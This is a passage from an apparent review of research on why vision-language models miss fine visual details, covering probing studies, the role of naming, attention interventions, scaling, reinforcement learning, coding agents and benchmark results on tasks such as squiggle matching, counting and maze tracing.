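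Fu and colleagues then tested whether visual information is lost as it passes through the language model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder alone, so the information is mostly preserved. Tuning extra vectors at the start of the prompt helped somewhat, so awkward wording explains only part of the gap. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual vectors.

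*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found similar information in the vectors that the language model's attention heads compute from the image. An attention head is the part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens each token draws on. The best of these vectors matched points between images about as well as strong vision encoders. The vectors' accuracy rose sharply after the first third of the layers, then fell steadily. But the comparison uses the best result over all heads and layers, and a model has no such guide to which vectors are useful.

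### Details that have no name

In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Shahgir, Chen and colleagues proposed that language models use visual details mainly when they can name them. A model can match a pedal on one bicycle with a pedal on another by naming both and comparing the words. It can't do this for a joint between two frame tubes, which has no common name.

Shahgir and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of photographs from SPair-71k, a dataset that marks the same points on every object of a type. The first image has a reference point, and the model must choose the matching point from four options in the second, so guessing scores 25%. They sorted the points by hand, which gave 11,362 questions about points with well-known names and 11,792 about points without.

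The model answered either immediately or after reasoning in words. The researchers also applied a test that they call a probe, although it needs no training. They took the visual tokens around each marked point and computed, for each option $O$,

$$
s(O) = \sum_{i \in \text{REF}} \max_{j \in O} \text{sim}(h_i, h_j)
$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of single visual tokens in one layer of the language model, and sim measures how similar they are. Each token around the reference point is paired with the most similar token around the option. The test is right if the correct option has the highest total.

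They repeated the comparison with drawings and faces. The drawings were of ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and of random closed scribbles, which they call squiggles. The faces were of celebrities the model could identify and of invented people. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column is the probe's lead over the better of the two kinds of answer.

| Items (accuracy, %) | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Probe | Gap (points) |
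|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Recognised faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The results for points and shapes fit the naming account well. When a name was available, the model used nearly everything the probe could find. The results for faces support the account much less. The gap between the probe and the model hardly changes between celebrities and strangers, and the probe did worse on strangers, so the model's vectors distinguish unfamiliar faces less clearly. Each model also recognised only 8 to 11 of the celebrities.

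Other model families showed the same pattern for shapes. After reasoning, InternVL3.5-8B matched 89.9% of the common shapes but only 27.6% of the squiggles, while the probe scored about 90% on the common shapes and 87% on the squiggles. But for points in photographs, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B had larger gaps on named points than on unnamed ones. Both models scored near chance when answering immediately, so they may have been too weak to benefit from names.

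Reasoning in words lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points. This drop is better evidence for a "verbalization bottleneck" than the four examples in BabyVision, because it comes from comparing the same model with and without written reasoning. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B described a "roof-like" structure at the top of the reference squiggle, claimed to find it in option B and chose wrongly. But reasoning raised accuracy in other cases, by 2.7 points for Gemma 3 12B on squiggles and by 7.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on unnamed points.

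Names seem to matter for more than small details. When asked to find a painting in the same style as another, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0% after reasoning if it could identify the painters and 37.2% if it couldn't. For the recognised painters, the probe did no better than the written answer, probably because style is spread over the whole picture and the similarity test compares single tokens.

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether the models produce names internally. This method applies the language model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and shows which word that vector is closest to producing. In Gemma 3 12B, the visual tokens of a star gave unrelated words until about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". A token from a squiggle gave "legs".

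They then measured how different the words for two shapes were. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words that the lens gives for the two shapes' tokens, the distance is

$$
D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}
$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets are the same and 1 when they share no words. From layer 4 onwards, common shapes had larger distances than squiggles. This shows that the models label common shapes more distinctly, but it does not show that they compare the labels to answer.

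### Teaching names and teaching comparison

A better test is to give the squiggles names. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to name individual squiggles, using images with at most two shapes and no comparisons between images. Some models learned ordinary words such as "brick", others human names such as "John", and others random six-character strings. The researchers then tested these models on the original matching task. Separately, they fine-tuned the same two models on the matching task, with 1,000 pairs of images, and tested them on new squiggles.

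| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL-2B: squiggles matched (%) | Gemma 3 4B: squiggles matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings as names | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary object names | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| Matching squiggles directly | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Even meaningless names more than doubled accuracy, although the models had never practised the comparison. After training, Qwen identified both the reference and option D as a stack of bricks in its written reasoning and chose D, as the naming account predicts. But the probe's accuracy also rose, so learning the names made the squiggles' vectors more distinct as well as giving the model words to compare.

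Direct training worked better and didn't depend on names. Models trained on squiggles with 30 anchor points, the random points through which the program draws the curve, could also match mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. On mazes with a grid size of 5, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 90.5% for Qwen and from 31.9% to 99.3% for Gemma. Accuracy was lower on more complex shapes, at 61.4% and 63.2% for squiggles with 100 anchor points. The logit lens gave less distinct words for the squiggles after direct training than after training with ordinary names, even though the model was more accurate.

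Shahgir and colleagues infer that the original weakness is a learned shortcut. A model can answer most questions in ordinary training by naming what is in the picture, so that training does little to teach it to compare shapes directly. The architecture allows direct comparison, since the same network learned it from 1,000 examples and applied the skill to shapes it had no names for.

The experiment supports the claim about architecture better than the claim about how the shortcut arose. The study did not include pretraining a VLM on different data to see whether the preference for names would disappear. The transfer to photographs was also uneven. After training on squiggles, Qwen's immediate answers improved by 15.7 points on named points but only 5.7 on unnamed ones. If the training had mainly replaced naming with visual comparison, performance on unnamed points should have improved at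 least as much.

### Where the information stops having influence

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, disputes that names explain the gap. The probe in *VLMs Need Words* is given the locations of the reference and the four options, while the model has to find them itself. In Zhang's version of the squiggle task, the correct option is an exact copy of the reference in a new position. Because the pixels are identical, a comparison at the marked locations is almost perfect even at the encoder's output, so its accuracy reflects the image rather than anything the model has worked out.

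Zhang therefore trained a probe on the vector at the position where the model produces its answer, so the probe could use only information that had reached that position. To correct for any bias toward certain letters, Zhang also fitted a small classifier to the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D. After this correction, the probe was still more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, by 21.3 points on squiggles and 19.0 points on shapes with names. Names raised the accuracy of both the model and the probe by about the same amount.

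The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the earlier one, Qwen3-VL-8B matched nearly all the common shapes, which left no gap to measure. With Zhang's shapes and answer format, it matched only 63% of the nameable shapes. Zhang also scored only immediate answers, so the result isn't evidence for or against the harm from reasoning in words. It does show that a model can fail to use a correct comparison even when the shapes have names.

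Zhang then tested whether the information the probe had found affects the model's answer. Removing it from the model's vector, or making it two or four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This suggests that the model wasn't using the information, and that the probe's 64% on squiggles didn't mean the model was close to answering correctly. However, the test may not be very sensitive. When Zhang pushed the same vector towards a different letter, the answer switched on fewer than 4% of the squiggle items, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes.

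On SPair-71k questions, which involve matching points on photographed objects, the models fail at an earlier stage. The probe at the answer position did no better than the models' own answers, so it found no hidden correct answer there. But comparing the visual tokens at the marked locations beat that probe by 16.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 25.9 for InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 for Gemma 3 12B. The visual tokens therefore contain matching information that does not reach the answer position.

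In Qwen3-VL, the encoder processes the two images separately, so the language model has to compare them. Zhang looked for the attention heads that let tokens of the second image use information from the first, and selected 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Spreading their attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy on squiggles from 41.2% to 24.0%, which is about chance. The same change to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. On the photographed objects, changing the 32 selected heads lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, which suggests that the model hardly used them for that task.

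Zhang then froze the encoder and trained small additions to the language model on 2,000 questions about the photographed objects.

| What Zhang trained in Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy on new photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 |
| The 32 selected heads | 71.2 |
| 32 random heads in the same layers | 67.7 |
| Attention in every layer of the language model | 79.2 |

This is better evidence than any probe that the model had been leaving visual information unused. Training did not change the encoder, and the test photographs were new, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to answer at least 79% of the questions. The evidence that those particular heads matter is weaker, because randomly chosen heads recovered most of the gain. The equivalent training in InternVL3.5-8B raised accuracy on photographed objects by 25 points but lowered it on squiggles from 52.6%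 to 36.6%.

A model can also recognise the subject of a picture but fail to use that recognition to answer a question. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four open models factual questions about pictured people, landmarks, paintings, plants and animals. They counted a subject as recognised only if the model confirmed that the picture showed it and rejected three wrong alternatives. In 13–21% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the subject and got the fact wrong, but answered correctly once the question named the subject.

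Those questions require knowledge as well as sight, so they provide little evidence about counting or tracing. The labels describe how the model behaved in a series of tests, and the researchers warn against reading them as causes. Still, the result fits the squiggle experiment, where supplying a name also let the model use information it had failed to use before.

### How many errors come from unused information

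Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate the share of errors in which the model had the necessary evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the visual tokens contained evidence of both the object and the correct property. The probe applied the model's output layer to these tokens, as the logit lens does, and checked whether the right word ranked above its competitors, such as "red" above "green".

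The probe found such evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe makes mistakes, the researchers also derived a lower limit. They changed each image to make the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object, and ran the probe again. If $m$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original image, and $m_-$ is that share after the change, then the true share of errors with unused evidence is at least

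$$
1 - \frac{m}{m_-}
$$

If the probe finds no evidence in 30% of the errors and in 75% of the blurred images, the limit is 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 60%. The probe still reports evidence in the other 25% of the blurred images, and the formula uses that 25% as the false-alarm rate. On the real data, the limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The limits hold only if the probe's false-positive rate is no higher when the evidence is truly missing than on the blurred images. This might not be true for objects with a typical colour, because "yellow" may rank highly for a token that the language model links with bananas, whether or not the encoder recorded the colour. The probe also receives a box around the object, so errors in which the model looked at the wrong object count as "unused".

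Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) also improved answers, without any training, by using the model's own attention to highlight the relevant part of the image. This worked in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. Both results suggest that models fail partly because they don't attend to the right place, and that this isn't limited to one model family. But colours and materials have names and usually fill a region, so the percentages from *Encoded but Unused* may not hold for crossings and small gaps.

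### What probes leave open

A probe for line crossings has one fixed task, while a general-purpose model must also determine whether to count lines, read a legend or describe a trend. Some performance gap between the two is therefore likely, and its size depends on how much help the probe gets.

A probe may also learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. To check, researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. When Chandhok and colleagues did this with LLaVA-NeXT, the encoder probe for counting scored 23.8%, about chance, so it wasn't powerful enough to produce its high score from arbitrary labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* repeats the shuffling 1,000 times for each probe and compares the real score with the top 5% of the shuffled scores.

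Shuffling can't rule out a cue that correlates with the right answer. Four objects usually cover more of a picture than one, so a probe could do well at counting by measuring how full the image is. Ruling this out would require balanced images, some with a few large objects and others with many small ones.

All these probes used open models, most with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families have different encoders, yet all show a gap between what the encoder records and what the model answers. A shared training practice is therefore a plausible cause, and it may also affect GPT, Gemini and Claude. Only the developers of those three can run the same tests on them, because the tests require access to the models' internal vectors.

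## Whether scale, training and tools remove the failures

Outside researchers can't examine the internals of GPT, Gemini or Claude, but they can test whether the failures persist when models get larger, train on different tasks, reason for longer or run their own code. The proposed explanations predict different results. If training fixes a failure without a change in architecture, the architecture didn't make that failure unavoidable. If the encoder has discarded a detail, neither a larger language model nor longer reasoning should recover it, although zooming in on part of the image might. If the model has the detail but doesn't use it, a little training on the right task could help a lot. If the errors come from expectations learned from the web, a model that has learned more from the web may make them more often.

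A failure that persists after training is harder to interpret, because the training may have been badly suited to the task.

### Larger models

Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL on BabyVision, from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, all with extended reasoning.

| Kind of puzzle (accuracy, %) | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine visual differences | 12.1 | 12.7 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
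| Tracking lines and paths | 14.9 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Three-dimensional structure | 19.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 20.9 |
| Visual patterns | 14.4 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| All | 14.6 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 |

The largest model has almost 60 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 7.6 points higher, or about 1.3 points for each doubling in size. At that rate, the largest model would need more than 50 further doublings to match the adults' 94.1%. The 8B model did slightly worse than the 4B, by about six questions out of 388.

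Increasing model size helped most with visual patterns, then with fine differences, and hardly at all with tracking or three-dimensional structure. On mazes, the smallest model scored 28.3% and the largest 11.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these skills may need changes in architecture or training, not just more parameters. Their comparison varied only size, so it can't show which of those changes is needed.

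Counting in scientific figures also improves unevenly with model size. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), Qwen models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters answered 47.8%, 43.5% and 65.2% of the counting questions correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 76.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.2%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had fewer than 50 counting questions, so the 235-billion-parameter model answered only about eight more correctly than the 8-billion-parameter one.

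Larger models can be more biased on images that contradict a learned expectation. Vo and colleagues used VLMBias to compare a small and a large model from each of two open families. The last column below is approximate, calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) | Other wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12.15 | 58.96 | 29 |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 13.60 | 72.31 | 14 |
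| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.62 | 52.56 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.87 | 67.94 | 18 |

The larger models were about as accurate as the smaller ones, but more of their errors matched the expected answer. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised more associations, which supports the explanation based on web data. But they compared only two pairs of models, and they varied model size rather than the amount of web data. In a third family, Molmo, the larger model had a lower bias rate (23.92%) than the smaller one (32.80%). Molmo's developers had trained it to count, so the effect of size may depend on what else a model has learned.

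### Training on the puzzles

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-VL-8B by training it on puzzles like those in BabyVision. They collected 1,400 new examples covering the same four kinds of puzzle and used reinforcement learning for about three days. The model attempted each puzzle ten times, and a second model compared its answers with the correct one. In the standard form of this method, called GRPO, attempt $i$ gets the score

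$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}
$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the ten attempts. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all ten attempts are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. A puzzle that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in ten attempts with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%.

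Accuracy rose steadily on the training puzzles and on similar ones held back from training. On BabyVision, it rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, slightly above the score of the 32B model without this training. The model gained 6.7 points on fine differences and 5.9 each on three-dimensional structure and visual patterns. The largest gain was in completing flat patterns, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 45.0%.

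Tracking did not improve, going from 10.8% to 9.6%, a difference of one question. Following curves through intersections stayed at zero, and connecting lines fell from 12.3% to 3.5%. Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly encourages longer and better-organised written reasoning, which is little use for following a line. Another possible reason is that a model that never follows a curve correctly has no successes to learn from. But this can't explain the results on mazes or connecting lines, where the model had some successes before training.

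The experiment shows that training can fix some of these failures without changing the architecture. But the trained model still got 82% of BabyVision wrong, and a single run with 1,400 examples can't show what additional training would achieve.

### Models trained to count

Models trained to point at objects by giving coordinates did much better on VLMBias. Vo and colleagues tested three of them, Moondream-2B and two sizes of Molmo, which averaged 36.02%. The five commercial models averaged 17.05%, and the four Pixtral and Qwen models averaged 14.06%.

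| Subject (mean accuracy, %) | Commercial models | Models trained to count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12 | 56.35 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 50.28 |
| Game boards | 2.26 | 38.69 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 32.06 |
| Logos | 6.13 | 15.22 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 53.37 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 6.15 |

Pointing probably helps because the model has to locate each leg it counts in the image. Moondream's answer was the number of coordinates it gave, so it couldn't just write "4". It has only two billion parameters, but it counted the altered animals' legs correctly 74.36% of the time.

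The Molmo models could answer with or without pointing. They pointed 39% of the time when given a question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and 63% of the time when given an instruction such as "Count the legs of this animal." Their accuracy rose from 29.49% with the first wording to 45.29% with the second. The same change raised the commercial models' accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Molmo-72B was correct on 90.11% of the animals when it pointed. That figure alone could be misleading, because the model may have pointed more often when the images were clearer. The effect of the wording is better evidence because both wordings were tested on the same images.

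Molmo and Moondream are also transformers and must also have learned that dogs have four legs, so neither the architecture nor that expectation makes the error on a five-legged dog unavoidable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training to count, because these models differ from GPT and Gemini in many other ways.

The benefit also didn't extend to every task. The models trained to count scored near chance on the illusions, which require comparing lines or circles. They did worse than the commercial models on the patterned grids, perhaps because they first had to find the right cell. Other fixes have also had narrow effects. Combining five encoders improved scores on MMVP far more than on general benchmarks. Models that learned to match squiggles could also match mazes, but that task doesn't require solving the mazes.

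### Longer reasoning

The commercial models can also reason for longer before they answer. Vo and colleagues grouped the VLMBias answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by the amount of reasoning before each answer. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so after the peak the models gave the expected wrong answer less often but gave other wrong answers more often.

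This doesn't prove that too much reasoning does harm, because the models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest about the images that were hardest for them. For 36.1% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens at all.

Telling the five commercial models to double-check their answers raised mean accuracy by only 2.70 points. Repeating the questions didn't help much either. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 93% of the time on average, and they rated their confidence at 91%.

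ActiveVision is a better test of reasoning length because Zhang and colleagues set the reasoning effort themselves and used the same items at each setting. GPT-5.5 scored 2 out of 85 with no reasoning and 9 at the highest setting, which cost nearly 100 times as much per item. Without reasoning, it did no better than when it received the question without the image. Spending 31 times as much per item did not improve Claude Fable 5's score.

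More reasoning also changed GPT-5.5's default answer when it compared two panels. With no reasoning, it reported 27% of the real differences but also flagged 21% of the cases where nothing had changed, so it was close to guessing. From medium effort upwards, it reported no differences, so the extra reasoning made it more cautious but no better at seeing what had changed.

### Answering with a drawing

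If models lose track of a line because they have to describe it in words, drawing the answer should help. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 BabyVision questions for image generators, which had to circle the figure that didn't match or draw a route on the picture. Google's NanoBanana-Pro scored highest, at 18.3%. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 9.8% and Qwen-Image-Edit 4.8%.

All three generators scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines, the tasks for which drawing should be most useful. This counts against the idea that the main obstacle is putting the route into words. But a generator might be able to solve a maze and still not draw the route accurately. NanoBanana-Pro scored higher, 35.4%, on circling the figure that differed from the rest, a task that requires much less precise drawing.

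### Writing code to inspect the image

Code can often solve a visual problem without the model having to see the answer. For example, a program can separate light areas from dark ones, group the neighbouring pixels and count the groups. Zhang and colleagues gave three coding agents the ActiveVision images and let them write and run such programs.

| Model | Without tools (%) | As a coding agent (%) | Traversal items solved by the agent, out of 25 |
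|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 10.6 | 37.6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 2.4 | 24.7 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 3.5 | 50.6 | 10 |

The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits each candidate. They solved between 43% and 66% of those items. All but Fable 5 still had difficulty following routes, and none of the agents could count the loops in a tangle.

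An agent gains less from code if it can't tell when the code has gone wrong. Suppose a program gives the right answer with probability $t$, and the agent recognises a wrong answer with probability $d$. It accepts every right answer, and after each rejection it tries another method with the same chance of success. Its final accuracy is

$$
\frac{t}{1 - d(1-t)}
$$

If the programs are right 40% of the time, an agent that never notices an error stays at 40%. One that notices half of the errors and tries again reaches 57%, and one that notices nine in ten reaches 87%. Running more programs doesn't help an agent that rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

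One of the Zhang and colleagues examples shows how easily an error can pass unnoticed. The agent had to count the enclosed regions in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network without crossings, the number of regions is

$$
F = E - V + 1
$$

where $E$ is the number of strands and $V$ the number of beads. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 10. The agent's program confused parts of the network with cracks between the stones and found 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 12. The formula was correct and the answer was plausible. To discover the mistake, the agent would have had to compare the program's marks with the picture and notice the missing beads.

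In another example, the program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and found a route through it. The agent looked at the route drawn on the maze and concluded that it never crossed a wall, though a person could see the error at a glance. The researchers describe only four such cases and don't report how many of the wrong answers an agent could have caught by looking.

Code reads the pixels directly, so it can bypass both a weak encoder and a language model that doesn't use what the encoder recorded. The gains show that the models could interpret many of the questions and produce a method for answering them, but not which of the two weaknesses caused the failures. The agents still took 12 to 15 minutes per item, while people took about half a minute and answered nearly every item correctly.

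A model also has to identify when it needs a tool. In the test by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini could crop and enlarge the VLMBias images, but it used tools for only 29.66% of the questions. On images of the same size, its accuracy was 23.18% without access to tools and 25.08% with access. It scored 51.59% on the questions where it used them, though these may have been easier. When it used tools on altered animals, its accuracy was only 8.33%, so zooming in often did not overcome its bias towards four legs.

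### Newer models

New models score much higher on some of the older benchmarks. ByteDance reports that its Seed2.0 Pro scores 98.6% on BlindTest, and the other scores in its comparison range from 77.2% to 97.5%. In 2024, the best model averaged 77.84%.

ByteDance has also published scores for several families on BabyVision and VLMBias.

| Model | BabyVision (%) | VLMBias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.4 | 42.8 |
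| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4 | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 60.6 | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite (0428 version) | 64.7 | 80.6 |

ByteDance reported these figures itself, and its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* presents the results on all three benchmarks as industry-leading. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* attributes the claim of top scores to the company. ByteDance may also have scored VLMBias differently from Vo and colleagues, so the exact gains since 2025 are uncertain.

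The gap between GPT and Gemini has narrowed on one benchmark and widened on another. On BabyVision, GPT-5.2 was 15 points behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview in January 2026, while GPT-5.4 is only one point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On VLMBias, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within about two points of each other, but GPT-5.4 is now 31 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such uneven progress would be surprising if only a fundamental change in architecture could remove these failures. It is easier to explain if the developers have been working on different weaknesses.

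High scores on VLMBias may also reflect training on similar images, because the benchmark has been public since 2025. Claude Sonnet 5 was still right less than half the time on the newly made altered images in CounterCount.

Progress on BlindTest hasn't carried over to harder versions of the same skills either. Zhang and colleagues found in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could follow almost none of ActiveVision's routes. A rope that crosses itself many times is evidently much harder for these models than two crossing lines on a white background.

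*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) shows both the GPT and Gemini families improving on a wider mix of tasks. On three of its measures, GPT-5 scored 42% to 71% and GPT-5.5 scored 56% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% to 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from 66% to at least 82%.

Models can rank quite differently on other precise visual tasks. *PointerBench* (2026) tests whether models can point to exact places on a screen. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.2%, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%, although Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of ActiveVision without tools. A model can therefore locate small targets accurately and still be unable to trace a route, though a clean screen is easier to read than a photograph of tangled rope. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored just 3.1% on PointerBench, but mainly because it gave its coordinates in the wrong format, so the score is a poor measure of its vision.

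ByteDance's comparison and ActiveVision both predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On related tests, these models have improved in some respects but not others. Astra and Argon scored above 90% on BLINK's spatial-relation questions, but the flat picture in CueClash still misled Opus 5.5.

### Ten years of scene descriptions

Over a longer period, progress in describing ordinary scenes has been much more even. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025: four older image-captioning systems and five newer GPT and Gemini models.

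The models described 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complex social situations, such as a nurse giving a laughing boy an injection. For each picture, 20 people wrote descriptions and 50 others voted for the best. The researchers measured how close in meaning each model's description was to the winner. On the film stills, the older models' descriptions scored below even the lowest-ranked human ones, while the newer models' descriptions came close to the highest-ranked. The newer models did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so memorization of famous films alone doesn't explain their scores.

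Murlidaran and Eckstein also found that the newer models rarely missed a relevant object, misidentified one or invented one. The main remaining difference was that the models sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did. The researchers measured this by covering a third of the picture at a time and checking which covering changed the description most. The measure is coarse because it uses only three regions per picture. These differences also had the smallest effect on the quality of the descriptions.

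The study doesn't test counting or tracing, and it warns against concluding that models now match people at every visual task. A good one-sentence description of a street doesn't require an exact count of its windows. Training on captions also practises scene description most directly, so one would expect competing developers to improve that skill at the same time.
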